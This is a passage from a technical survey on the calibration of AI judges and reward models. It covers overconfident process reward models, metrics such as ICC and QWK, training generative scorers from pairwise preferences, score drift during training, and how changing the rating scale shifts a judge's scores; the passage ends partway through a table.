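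Accuracy and calibration also improved together in a smaller comparison on the original RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.6 percent accuracy and an ECE of 26.7 percent for a Qwen baseline. It also tested two versions of a reward model that predicts probabilities for ordered quality levels. One reached 81.0 percent accuracy with an ECE of 10.6 percent, and the other reached 90.9 percent with an ECE of 5.2 percent.

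### Overconfident process reward models

Developers often read a process reward model's score as the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. They can't observe this probability directly, but they can estimate it by having a language model continue the solution several times and calculating the fraction of continuations that succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that such estimates are noisy with few continuations. If the true probability is 50 percent, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

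Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a leading small process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, this way in *Know What You Don't Know*. Six language models wrote solutions to problems from MATH500, which resembles the reward model's training data, and from the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The success rates below are for a single attempt from the start.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH500: success | MATH500: ECE | AIME: success | AIME: ECE |
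|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

Overestimates made up 71 to 92 percent of the reward model's squared error on MATH500 and 97 to 99 percent on AIME.

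This does no harm when a system only ranks solutions, but Park and colleagues also used the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For a 99 percent chance of at least one correct solution (C = 99 percent), a problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.9 per attempt needs two attempts, and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. With the reward model's original scores, the system generated about one solution per problem out of a possible 64, and the smallest Llama model solved 22.8 percent of MATH500. With all 64 attempts, the same model solved 47.6 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model on success rates from 500 training problems. With the new scores, the system used 64 percent of the possible attempts and solved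 46.2 percent of the problems.

Fine-tuning also reduced this Llama model's ECE on AIME from 0.24 to 0.004. But the model almost never solves an AIME problem, so a constant prediction of zero would have achieved about the same ECE.

One reason for the optimism is that a process reward model doesn't know which language model will finish the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a score r into two parts:

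r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Here q₁ is the success probability of the language model that produced the training labels, and q₂ is that of the model now solving the problem. When the two models were the same, the errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problems but were much larger for a collection left out of training. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also reports overestimation, though it shares an author, Greenewald, with the study by Park and colleagues. Unless the score depends on which model is solving the problem, it can't be calibrated for both a strong solver and a weak one.

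### Errors in ratings

For ratings, let J_i be the judge's score for answer i and H_i the human rating. Three simple measures are

signed bias = (1/n) Σ (J_i − H_i),

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |J_i − H_i|,

spread ratio = standard deviation of J / standard deviation of H.

Suppose people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A scores them 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 and 4, while judge B gives each a 3. Judge A has a correlation of 1 with the human ratings, a bias of +0.5, a mean absolute error of 1 and a spread ratio of 0.25. Judge B has no bias and a mean absolute error of 1.2, only slightly more than A's, but it doesn't separate the answers at all.

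The ECE also works for ratings, with one bin per judge score and the average human rating in place of f_b. Judge B then has a calibration error of zero, because the answers it scored 3 have an average rating of 3, while judge A has an error of 1. Judge A is still the better judge, because multiplying its scores by 4 and subtracting 11 gives exactly the human ratings, whereas no formula can recover the ratings from judge B's scores. Two rated answers would be enough to find the formula for judge A.

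The intraclass correlation (ICC) combines order and scale in one number. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which ignores shifts in the scale. For the agreement between single raters, the formula is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1) · MS_E + (k/n) · (MS_R − MS_E)),

where n is the number of answers and k the number of raters. The three mean squares come from an analysis of variance and measure differences between answers (MS_I), differences between raters (MS_R) and the remaining variation (MS_E). With one judge, one human rating per answer and many answers, this is approximately

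2 · cov(J, H) / (var(J) + var(H) + bias²).

The covariance in the numerator is large when the scores rise and fall together. Bias lowers the result, as does a spread that is too narrow or too wide.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is for whole-number scores on a scale with K levels:

QWK = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (K − 1)².

O_ij is the number of answers that people rated i and the judge scored j. E_ij is the expected number after randomly shuffling the judge's scores among the answers. Expanding the squares turns QWK into the same expression as the approximate ICC, so the two measures differ little when there are many answers.

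| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | undefined |
| Signed bias | +0.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1.2 |
| Spread ratio | 0.25 | 0 |
| Calibration error by score | 1 | 0 |
| ICC | 0.48 | 0 |
| QWK, scores rounded (3.5 to 4) | 0.46 | 0 |

ICC and QWK correctly rank A above B, but they don't show what is wrong with A. Rangel and Davalos note that a judge that shifts every score and a judge that pulls scores towards the middle can have a similar QWK. For example, a judge that orders answers perfectly but has half the human spread gets a QWK of 0.8. A judge with the full human spread that scores every answer 0.71 human standard deviations too high also gets 0.8. Subtracting a constant would make the shifted judge perfect, while the compressed judge's scores need to be spread out.

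Bias alone is even easier to misread, because errors at the two ends of the scale cancel out. In the essay study, Kimi-K2.6 had a bias of −0.01 but avoided high and low marks as much as the other models did. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared AI judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The workers gave 61.1 percent of the answers a 7 or higher, while across 33 judge set-ups that share ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent. The set-up with the smallest bias, which used OpenAI's GPT-OSS, scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average but overstated the share by 17.3 percentage points, because too many of its scores lay near the threshold. When scores are used to estimate how many answers are good enough, it is best to check that share directly.

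A calibrated judge can have a spread ratio below 1, because it should keep its scores near the middle when it is unsure. If the items given each score have an average human rating equal to that score, the judge's spread ratio equals its correlation with the human ratings, so a calibrated judge with a correlation of 0.6 has a spread ratio of 0.6. In the essay study, the median spread ratio was 0.62 and the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.53, so the narrow spread is not in itself evidence of miscalibration.

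QWK rewards a wider spread of scores than calibration requires. The calibrated judge with a correlation of 0.6 has a QWK of 0.53. Stretching its scores to match the spread of the human ratings raises its QWK to 0.60, but also raises its mean squared error from 0.64 to 0.80 times the variance of those ratings. Tuning a judge for QWK may therefore make its individual scores less accurate.

### Human raters as the reference

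All these measures treat the human ratings as the truth, but raters disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites a survey that found chance-corrected agreement of 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective judgments of generated text. Random disagreement lowers a judge's correlation with the ratings and increases its absolute error, but on average it doesn't change the judge's bias. Lyu and Thompson had only one rating per answer, so their bias figures are more trustworthy than their correlations.

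Evaluators usually compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. This can overstate the judge's performance if the judge is compared with a panel's average, because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. Under the usual assumption of independent errors, another person's ratings would correlate at 0.68 with the average of 12 people. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with that average does worse than a person would, even though 0.6 is higher than 0.5. A fair test compares the judge and a held-out person with the same panel.

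Even a panel that agrees well may not provide the right target. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5. The judge was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and its score was the expected score. These are the average correlations over four aspects of quality:

| | With the three experts | With the five crowdworkers |
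|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One panel member, against the rest of that panel | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well, so their ratings weren't just noise, but the experts' average predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with which system had written the summary, whereas the experts' ratings varied between systems. When the judge was changed from the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times larger, the largest tested, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

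The experts had seen each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones, which probably increased their agreement. The study doesn't establish which panel was right, but it does show that calibrating a judge to "human ratings" requires specifying whose ratings.

Labels from another AI model are cheaper and often more consistent than human labels, but they can still differ from people's judgments. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items. Each group's average rating was highly reliable, but agreement between the two groups was lower on every scale tested. In the essay study, the median QWK was 0.48 between a model and the human raters, 0.53 between two models, and 0.63 between models from the same family.

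A judge can match an AI's reference scores partly by making the same mistakes as that AI. If both avoid the ends of the scale, their spread ratio will be close to 1, even if people use a much wider range.

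## Training a single-answer scorer from pairwise preferences

Because ratings on a fixed scale are expensive to collect and preference pairs are plentiful, several teams have used pairs to train generative reward models that score each answer on its own. The training rewards differ in detail, but most depend on little more than whether the preferred answer gets the higher score.

### The J1 recipe

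Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, describe how they trained such a judge at Meta:

1. They assembled 22,000 pairs of a good and a bad answer. For 17,000 requests from chatbot logs, a language model produced the bad answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the bad answer ended in a wrong result.
2. They split each pair, so that the judge saw the prompt with only one of the answers.
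3. The judge reasoned about what an ideal answer would contain, compared the answer with it and gave a score from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed.
4. The software put the two scores side by side again. The judge earned a reward of 1 if the good answer had the higher score, and 0 otherwise.

Reinforcement learning then made the judge more likely to reason and score in the ways that had earned rewards. No person had to compare the answers, because how each pair was constructed determined which answer counted as better.

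A judge that gives the good answer a 9 and the bad one an 8 earns a reward of 1. It earns the same reward for scores of 6 and 2, or 2 and 1, even though 9 and 8 rate both answers as excellent and 2 and 1 rate both as terrible. Halving all of the judge's scores, or only its scores for poems, would not change any reward. Bradley–Terry training leaves one constant per prompt undetermined but gives the gap between two scores a meaning, whereas this reward determines neither the constant nor the gap.

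One qualification is that a judge's scores vary from run to run, so a wide gap earns the reward more reliably than a narrow one. If each score varies around its average with standard deviation σ, and the two averages differ by Δ, then under a normal distribution

P(good answer scores higher) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 point earns the reward 76 percent of the time and a gap of 4 points 99.8 percent. Training therefore does push the two scores apart, but only relative to their random variation. The judge could get the same 99.8 percent with a gap of 1 point by reducing σ to 0.25. And the formula contains only the difference between the averages, so it makes no difference whether they lie near 9 or near 2.

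The level of the scores must then come from the starting model's tendencies and from the prompt, which specifies the scale. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained the smaller of their two judges with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They omitted the penalty for the larger judge to allow more exploration.

The spacing between scores depends on the judge's set-up. A variant of the judge was trained on the same pairs and used the same 0-to-10 scale, but was given both answers before scoring them. Its scores clustered around fewer values, and it left larger gaps between good and bad answers than the single-answer judge did. A 3-point gap therefore doesn't indicate the same difference in quality for both judges.

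### Test results for J1

Whitehouse and colleagues compared the single-answer judge with pairwise judges trained on the same data. They measured position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pairwise judge as right only if it picks the better answer in both orders. A single-answer judge scores each answer separately, so order can't change its verdict, but it can give both answers the same score. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, which has pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. The last column gives half credit for ties and for verdicts that change with the order.

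| Test | Model size | Judge | Position-consistent accuracy | Ties or changed verdicts | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 8B | single-answer | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| | 8B | pairwise | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| | 70B | single-answer | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| | 70B | pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| JudgeBench | 8B | single-answer | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| | 8B | pairwise | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.4% |
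| | 70B | single-answer | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |
| | 70B | pairwise | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |

The 8B pairwise judge here is the best of three variants and was rewarded in training only when it was right in both orders. The single-answer judge beats it in position-consistent accuracy by 10 points on PPE Correctness and 12 on JudgeBench. But this measure is harder on pairwise judges, because one that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders 25 percent of the time, while a single-answer judge with random scores and no ties would be right 50 percent of the time. If undecided cases get half credit, which is what a user would get on average by choosing at random, the two kinds of judge do about equally well on PPE Correctness, and each wins once on JudgeBench.

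This is still a good result for the single-answer judge, which ranks two answers about as well as a judge that can compare them directly. Training also helped it less with ranking than the headline figures suggest. The untrained 8B Llama model, scoring answers alone, had an accuracy of 42.9 percent with 25.1 percent ties, or 55.5 percent with half credit. Most of the 11-point improvement came from having fewer ties. (Averaging 32 runs, which breaks most of the remaining ties, raised the 70B judge from 65.0 to 74.8 percent.)

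All the benchmarks in the study ask which of two answers is better, so the results don't bear on calibration.

### DeepSeek's two training rules

When a prompt has several answers, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek give their model a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. The order of the rest doesn't matter, so the reward is still +1 if the best answer gets a 9, the second-best a 3 and the worst an 8. When a prompt has a single answer, the reward is +1 only if the model's score equals the reference rating.

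The rule for single answers ties the scores to a scale, but it rewards only an exact match with the reference rating. If that rating is 7, a score of 6 gets no more reward than a score of 1. A model that is unsure therefore earns the most reward by giving the most probable rating, which can be far from the average. Suppose that answers of a certain kind have a rating of 4 in 40 percent of cases, 8 in 30 percent and 9 in 30 percent. The model does best by always scoring them 4, although their average rating is 6.7. A penalty on the squared error would favour 6.7.

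When DeepSeek's model sees several answers together, it can pick the best one and then choose scores to match, so the scores may only express a comparison. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in the first stage of training, in which the model learned from its own successful assessments. On prompts where it kept failing, they told it which answer was best, and it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

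The model may apply what it learns about the scale from single answers to groups of answers, since the scale is the same. The main benchmarks test ranking, so they can't show whether this happens. The team's test on single answers also measured only whether correct answers outscored faulty ones.

### Scores built from written criteria

Written criteria could provide an absolute standard of quality, which pairwise preferences lack. If a rubric reserves 9 and 10 for fully correct solutions, a judge that follows it should not give a 9 to the better of two wrong solutions.

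Poor criteria add little, however. In a preliminary experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult chat prompts was 76.1 percent without criteria, 75.9 percent when it wrote its own before scoring, and 77.8 percent when the researchers kept only the criteria that had led to correct scores. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, the corresponding figures were 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 percent. The filter used the correct verdicts, so part of the gain from filtering comes from access to the answers.

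**PaTaRM.** The model that Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, describe combines fixed criteria for each type of task with one to three that it writes for the case at hand. The fixed criteria state what each range of scores means:

| Task | Criterion | What a 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | usefulness | clear and accurate, but may lack some detail |
| Mathematics | correctness | mostly correct, with minor mistakes |
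| Safety | safety | correct handling of the request, in the top range |

This gives the scores an absolute meaning, but that meaning varies by task. A 7 for safety can be a full success, while a 7 in mathematics means the solution contains a mistake, so a threshold of 7 would not be equally strict for both.

The model also determines how the criteria are combined. In one example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The better answer, which suggests soaking it in vinegar, gets 9 for usefulness, 8 for simplicity and 7 for safety, with an overall score of 8.3, slightly above the average of 8.0. The worse answer suggests a brush. The model adds comprehensiveness as a fourth criterion for this answer and gives it 6, 7, 4 and 2, with an overall score of 4.8, which is the rounded average. The two overall scores are therefore based on different criteria and calculated differently.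 When the model compares the same answers side by side, it writes out weights that add up to only 0.9, so even a perfect answer couldn't score above 9.

During training, PaTaRM scores each answer several times. Each score of the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the rejected answer's average, and each score of the rejected answer earns one if it is below the preferred answer's average. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. The size of the margin therefore has some effect on training, but the bonus for a larger margin doesn't depend on how much the answers differ in quality, so it also encourages wide gaps between nearly equal answers. The bonus was still useful. When Jian and colleagues gave the 8B model a fixed reward of 1.3 for any positive margin, its performance collapsed late in training.

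| 8B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without further training | 78.1% | 71.0% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% |

The Bradley–Terry model, trained on the same data, did better than PaTaRM on RewardBench. PaTaRM did much better on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers to test whether judgments depend on content. Both were also used to pick one answer from each set of eight written by a small model. PaTaRM's picks won 20.0 percent of comparisons with a reference model's answers, against 14.7 percent for the Bradley–Terry model's picks. When GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, the two did about equally well.

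It is unclear how much the criteria contributed, because the comparison didn't include a version without them. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 80.4 percent with only the fixed criteria, 81.2 percent with only the model's own criteria, and 81.4 percent with both.

**CE-RM.** Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, argue that a judge should not write new criteria for each answer, because answers to the same prompt then face different standards, as in the showerhead example. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-Max score answers one at a time in three ways:

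| Criteria | RewardBench (2 answers per prompt) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Written from the prompt and the answer | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

Shared criteria did best, and their advantage over separate criteria grew with the number of answers per prompt. This fits the argument, but three benchmarks that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a trend.

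Their own 4-billion-parameter model first writes criteria based on the prompt. It then scores the answer on each criterion, adjusts for anything the criteria missed, and gives an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In preliminary tests with finer steps, such as 0.1, the scores often did not match the evidence in the written evaluation.

For each training pair, the model writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate each answer twice. The reward for an evaluation of the preferred answer is the share of the rejected answer's scores that it exceeds. For an evaluation of the rejected answer, it is the share of the preferred answer's scores that it stays below. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons that come out right when the model uses it. These rewards again depend only on the order of the scores. Over five benchmarks, the model averaged 77.4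 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for the best other single-answer scorer that had results on all five. When Hu and colleagues used the model to train a chatbot, the chatbot's score on a creative-writing test rose from 14.4 to 49.1. With a version of the reward model that lacked shared criteria, the score reached 39.9.

For absolute scores, it matters more how much they vary when the model repeats the whole procedure with new criteria. Averaged over three benchmarks, this variance fell from 1.42 before training to 0.44 after, so the typical deviation fell from about 1.2 points to 0.7. With the criteria held fixed, the variance fell from 0.62 to 0.18. More than half of the variation therefore came from the choice of criteria, both before and after training.

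Stable scores can still be too high or too low, and how CE-RM uses its scale depends partly on how its designers selected the training data. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from about 2,200 evaluations by Qwen3-Max. Hu and colleagues kept one answer from each pair, chosen to spread the scores as evenly as possible over the scale. This probably discourages the model from scoring everything between 7 and 9, but an even spread would be wrong if people would rate most answers in that range.

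**Rubric-ARROW.** In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the criteria and another judges whether the answer meets each of them. The score is

s = Σ w_k · (p_k(true) − p_k(false)) / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and the probabilities are those the judge gives to the words "true" and "false". Suppose there are three criteria of equal weight, and the judge gives "true" probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 for one answer and 0.99, 0.60 and 0.30 for another, with the rest going to "false". Both answers meet two of the three criteria, so counting verdicts produces a tie. The formula gives them 0.46 and 0.26.

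The judge and the model that writes the criteria are trained in turns. When the judge is trained, each of its scores earns a reward if it is above the other answer's average score for the preferred answer, or below it for the rejected one, as in PaTaRM. When the criteria writer is trained, a set of criteria earns a reward if the judge ranks the two answers correctly with it, and long or repetitive lists are penalized. This stage uses only preferences, but it follows a first stage in which both models learned from examples with judgments by GPT-5 mini. Average accuracy on ten tests was 69.3 percent after the first stage and 73.1 percent after the second.

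The researchers examined ties on two benchmarks, and using probabilities instead of verdicts helped on one of them. On InfoBench, counting verdicts left 140 of 488 pairs tied, and the probabilities ordered 98 of these correctly. On IFBench, the probabilities ordered 68 of 115 tied pairs correctly, while random numbers ordered 67 correctly. The probabilities also changed some verdicts that had been right. Compared with counting verdicts and tossing a coin for ties, they raised accuracy from 78 to 84 percent on InfoBench but only from 70 to 71 percent on IFBench.

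The paper includes a theorem about the judge's reward. If the judge scores each answer n times, a score falls on the right side of the other answer's average with probability

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))).

With n = 1, this formula is J1's, and with more samples the judge receives the reward more often. Jiang and colleagues describe the reward as "calibrated for recovering the human preference", which means only that it favours the correct order. Adding 3 to every score leaves Δ unchanged, and doubling every score doubles both Δ and σ, so neither change affects the reward.

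### Unequal influence of equal weights

Even with equal weights, some criteria influence a score more than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this influence by a criterion's gain, which is the average score of answers that satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. Suppose a judge is asked whether an answer is under 100 words, and gives "yes" an average probability of 0.95 when it is and 0.05 when it isn't. When the judge is asked whether the tone is warm, the averages are 0.60 and 0.40. The gains are 0.90 and 0.20, so keeping to the length limit counts four and a half times as much as being warm.

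For a small Mistral judge, the average gain was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Using the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain lowered the share of answer groups ranked without any mistake from 74.6 to 71.7 percent. One reason is that small gains often occur on criteria the judge can hardly assess, and dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's random errors. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge ranked only 31.4 percent of groups correctly, because ties count as mistakes.

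Fan and colleagues study ranking, but their analysis also shows why such scores are hard to compare between prompts. They split the score on each criterion into three parts: a baseline that even failing answers receive, the gain if the answer satisfies the criterion, and an error. The baselines cancel when two answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, but not between prompts, because each prompt has its own criteria. For example, a letter that meets all its criteria may score lower than a summary that meets all of its own, only because the judge's confidence is lower for warmth than for length. Written criteria can therefore bring back the per-prompt constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

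Their own remedy clips extreme scores at limits computed from the group of answers being compared. This improved the rankings but makes an answer's score depend on the others in the group.

### Drift during training

Jian and colleagues tracked PaTaRM's average scores for the same validation answers during reinforcement learning, which shows what happens to the level of the scores when the reward depends on differences between them.

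| Model | Answers | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | preferred | 7.77 | 6.66 |
| 8B | rejected | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| 14B | preferred | 7.91 | 6.74 |
| 14B | rejected | 4.38 | 2.58 |

They present these figures as evidence that the model doesn't widen the gap by inflating its scores without limit, and the figures support that. But the scores of both preferred and rejected answers fell, even though the answers had not become worse. The midpoint between them dropped by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 1.5 for the 14B model. The 8B model's average for preferred answers fell to 5.91 before rising again, so a threshold of 6 would have been below that average at the start, above it for part of the training and below it again at the end. Over the same training stage, the model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 78.3 to 84.3 percent. Anyone who chose a threshold for one version of such a model would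 have to check it again for the next.

Reinforcement learning can change other unrewarded behaviour too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gnani.AI trained a language model on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics and science. The rewards didn't require the model to answer in the language requested. On questions about texts in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent.

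### Training with absolute labels

To determine the level of the scores, training needs some information about single answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* provides a direct comparison, because it describes the same type of model with and without such information. The model reads one answer and gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and its final score is the expected score. The basic version learns from pairs alone. If p(i) is the probability that the preferred answer gets score i, and q(j) the probability that the rejected one gets score j, training maximises

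P = Σ p(i) · q(j), summed over all i > j,

which is the probability that the preferred answer scores higher. A model that is certain of its scores gets P = 1 for 9 and 8, for 6 and 2, and for 2 and 1, so this version has the same freedom as J1.

The second version also labels each answer as bad (scores 1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). For the general data, an AI model assigned the labels, with some manual correction. In the simplest form of the method, the sum includes only combinations in which each score lies in the range for its answer's label. For example, scores of 9 and 8 count only if both answers are good, and scores of 6 and 2 count only if the preferred answer is normal and the other is bad.

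A flaw of this simple form is that it doesn't reward raising a good answer's score from 7 to 9 when the answer is paired with a bad one. The final method therefore includes some combinations outside the labelled ranges, so that training keeps raising the scores of good answers and lowering those of bad ones. The labels determine three broad levels, but not whether a good answer deserves a 7 or a 9.

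The labels hardly affected ranking, changing average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points across four model sizes. Their effect on the level was much larger. In the RewardBench comparison described earlier, the labelled version had half the calibration error of the unlabelled one and higher accuracy. This accuracy is probably the share of answers that the model put in the right level, since the labels lowered the share of pairs that the 32B model ordered correctly on the same benchmark from 91.3 to 88.9 percent.

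A second test used 100 answers that experts had chosen as clearly good and 100 as clearly bad. The version trained on pairs alone already scored most of the good answers above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5, although nothing in its training reward required this. It probably did so because the language model it started from had already learned what numbers on such a scale usually mean. Training with the labels as well moved the scores of good answers to between 7 and 9 and those of bad answers to between 1 and 3.

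This test gives better evidence of absolute quality than any pairwise benchmark can, because the good and bad answers came from different prompts. But it left out mediocre answers, which are the hardest to score, and the calibration error treats all scores within a level as equal. Neither result shows that people would rate an answer with a score of 8 higher than one with a score of 7.

The training data can also be only partly labelled. With 31,000 labelled pairs of role-playing answers, the model averaged 65.4 percent on a role-playing test. Adding an equal number of unlabelled pairs on general topics raised the average to 70.2 percent, while training on the same combined data without any labels gave 68.1 percent. However, the test checks whether the highest-scored answer to a question is good and the lowest-scored one is bad, so it mostly measures ranking.

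Raj and colleagues also trained a judge but have not released it. Their main evidence for its quality is that it beat a model about nine times its size on RM-Bench. RM-Bench tests whether a judge ranks answers correctly, so this result can't show whether the judge's scores match human ratings, regardless of the reward used to train it.

Hu and colleagues suggest training mostly on preference pairs, but also including a small number of answers with reliable human scores and rewarding the model for matching those scores.

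## What happens when the rating scale or format changes

Unless training fixes the level of a judge's scores, that level depends partly on the scale stated in the prompt. If a user replaces "from 0 to 5" with "from 0 to 100", every score should become 20 times as large, and nothing else should change.

### New numbers for the same judgment

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed only the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered questions from eight benchmarks and then scored its own answers on 13 different scales. To compare the scales, the researchers converted each score to its position between the lowest and highest possible values, expressed from 0 to 100. A 4 on the scale from 0 to 5 becomes 80, and so does 1.332 on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. These are the average converted scores on four of the benchmarks:

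| Scale | Arena-Hard (chat) | IFEval (following instructions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 86.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 87.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 85.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 85.4 |

On Arena-Hard, the average was 7.5 points lower on a 0.74–1.48 scale than on a 0–5 scale, and 9.1 points lower on a 0.3–0.7 scale. Switching from 0–5 to the more common 0–100 scale also lowered the average, by 4.1 points. The same switch raised the average on MATH-500 by 1.3 points, so no single correction would suit both tasks.

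Averages can hide changes in opposite directions, so Kim and colleagues also counted the answers whose converted score differed noticeably from their score on the 0–5 scale. These are the percentages, averaged over the other 12 scales:

| Benchmark | Differ by more than 10 points | Differ by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 26.0% | 13.9% |
| WildBench (chat) | 23.1% | 8.6% |
| WritingBench (writing) | 20.7% | 6.2% |
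| AIME (competition mathematics) | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| MATH-500 | 7.3% | 2.8% |

The researchers conclude that the rating scale matters more when the judge has to assess quality than when an answer is simply right or wrong. On average, differences exceeded 10 points in 19.9 percent of cases for quality tasks and 11.8 percent for right-or-wrong tasks. Arena-Hard is an exception, perhaps because nearly all of its answers scored close to the maximum.

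Some of these differences would also appear if the judge scored the same answers twice on one scale. The mildest change, from 0–5 to 0–10, gives a rough upper limit for this random variation. It moved 20 percent of the IFEval scores by more than 10 points, compared with 36.4 percent for the scale from 0.74 to 1.48. The unusual endpoints of that scale may therefore account for less than half of the disagreement on IFEval.

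The largest disagreements were on two scales where the judge often stopped short of the maximum. When its scores were converted to a 0–100 scale, 59.2 percent of those from a 3.7–4.7 scale and 81.5 percent of those from a 6.2–7.2 scale were more than 10 points away from the scores it gave directly on 0–100. For a 6–7 scale, the figure was 16 percent. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases, apparently as its top mark, but 7.0 converts to 80. On the 3.7–4.7 scale, its most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90. A 1.3–2.04 scale produced little disagreement because the judge often gave 2.0, which is close to the maximum.

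(The count of larger errors is less reliable. Kim and colleagues report that 57.7 percent of scores on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2 were off by more than 20 points, but a 7.0 is exactly 20 points below the maximum. Rounding in computer arithmetic, which turns 80 into 79.99999999999998, probably pushed many of these scores over the line.)

Telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer helped, particularly in mathematics. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of scores that were off by more than 10 points from 64.8 to 3.2 percent on MATH-500, but only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent on Arena-Hard. The instruction is clear when an answer is either right or wrong, but a judge still has to decide which chat answers are excellent. Listing all the permitted scores helped less, leaving 25.4 percent of scores off by that much on MATH-500 and 93.7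 percent on Arena-Hard.

Judges differ greatly in how well they adapt to an unusual scale. Kim and colleagues had 17 judges score science and mathematics answers on two scales, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. The second column below is the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one.

| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 12.7% |
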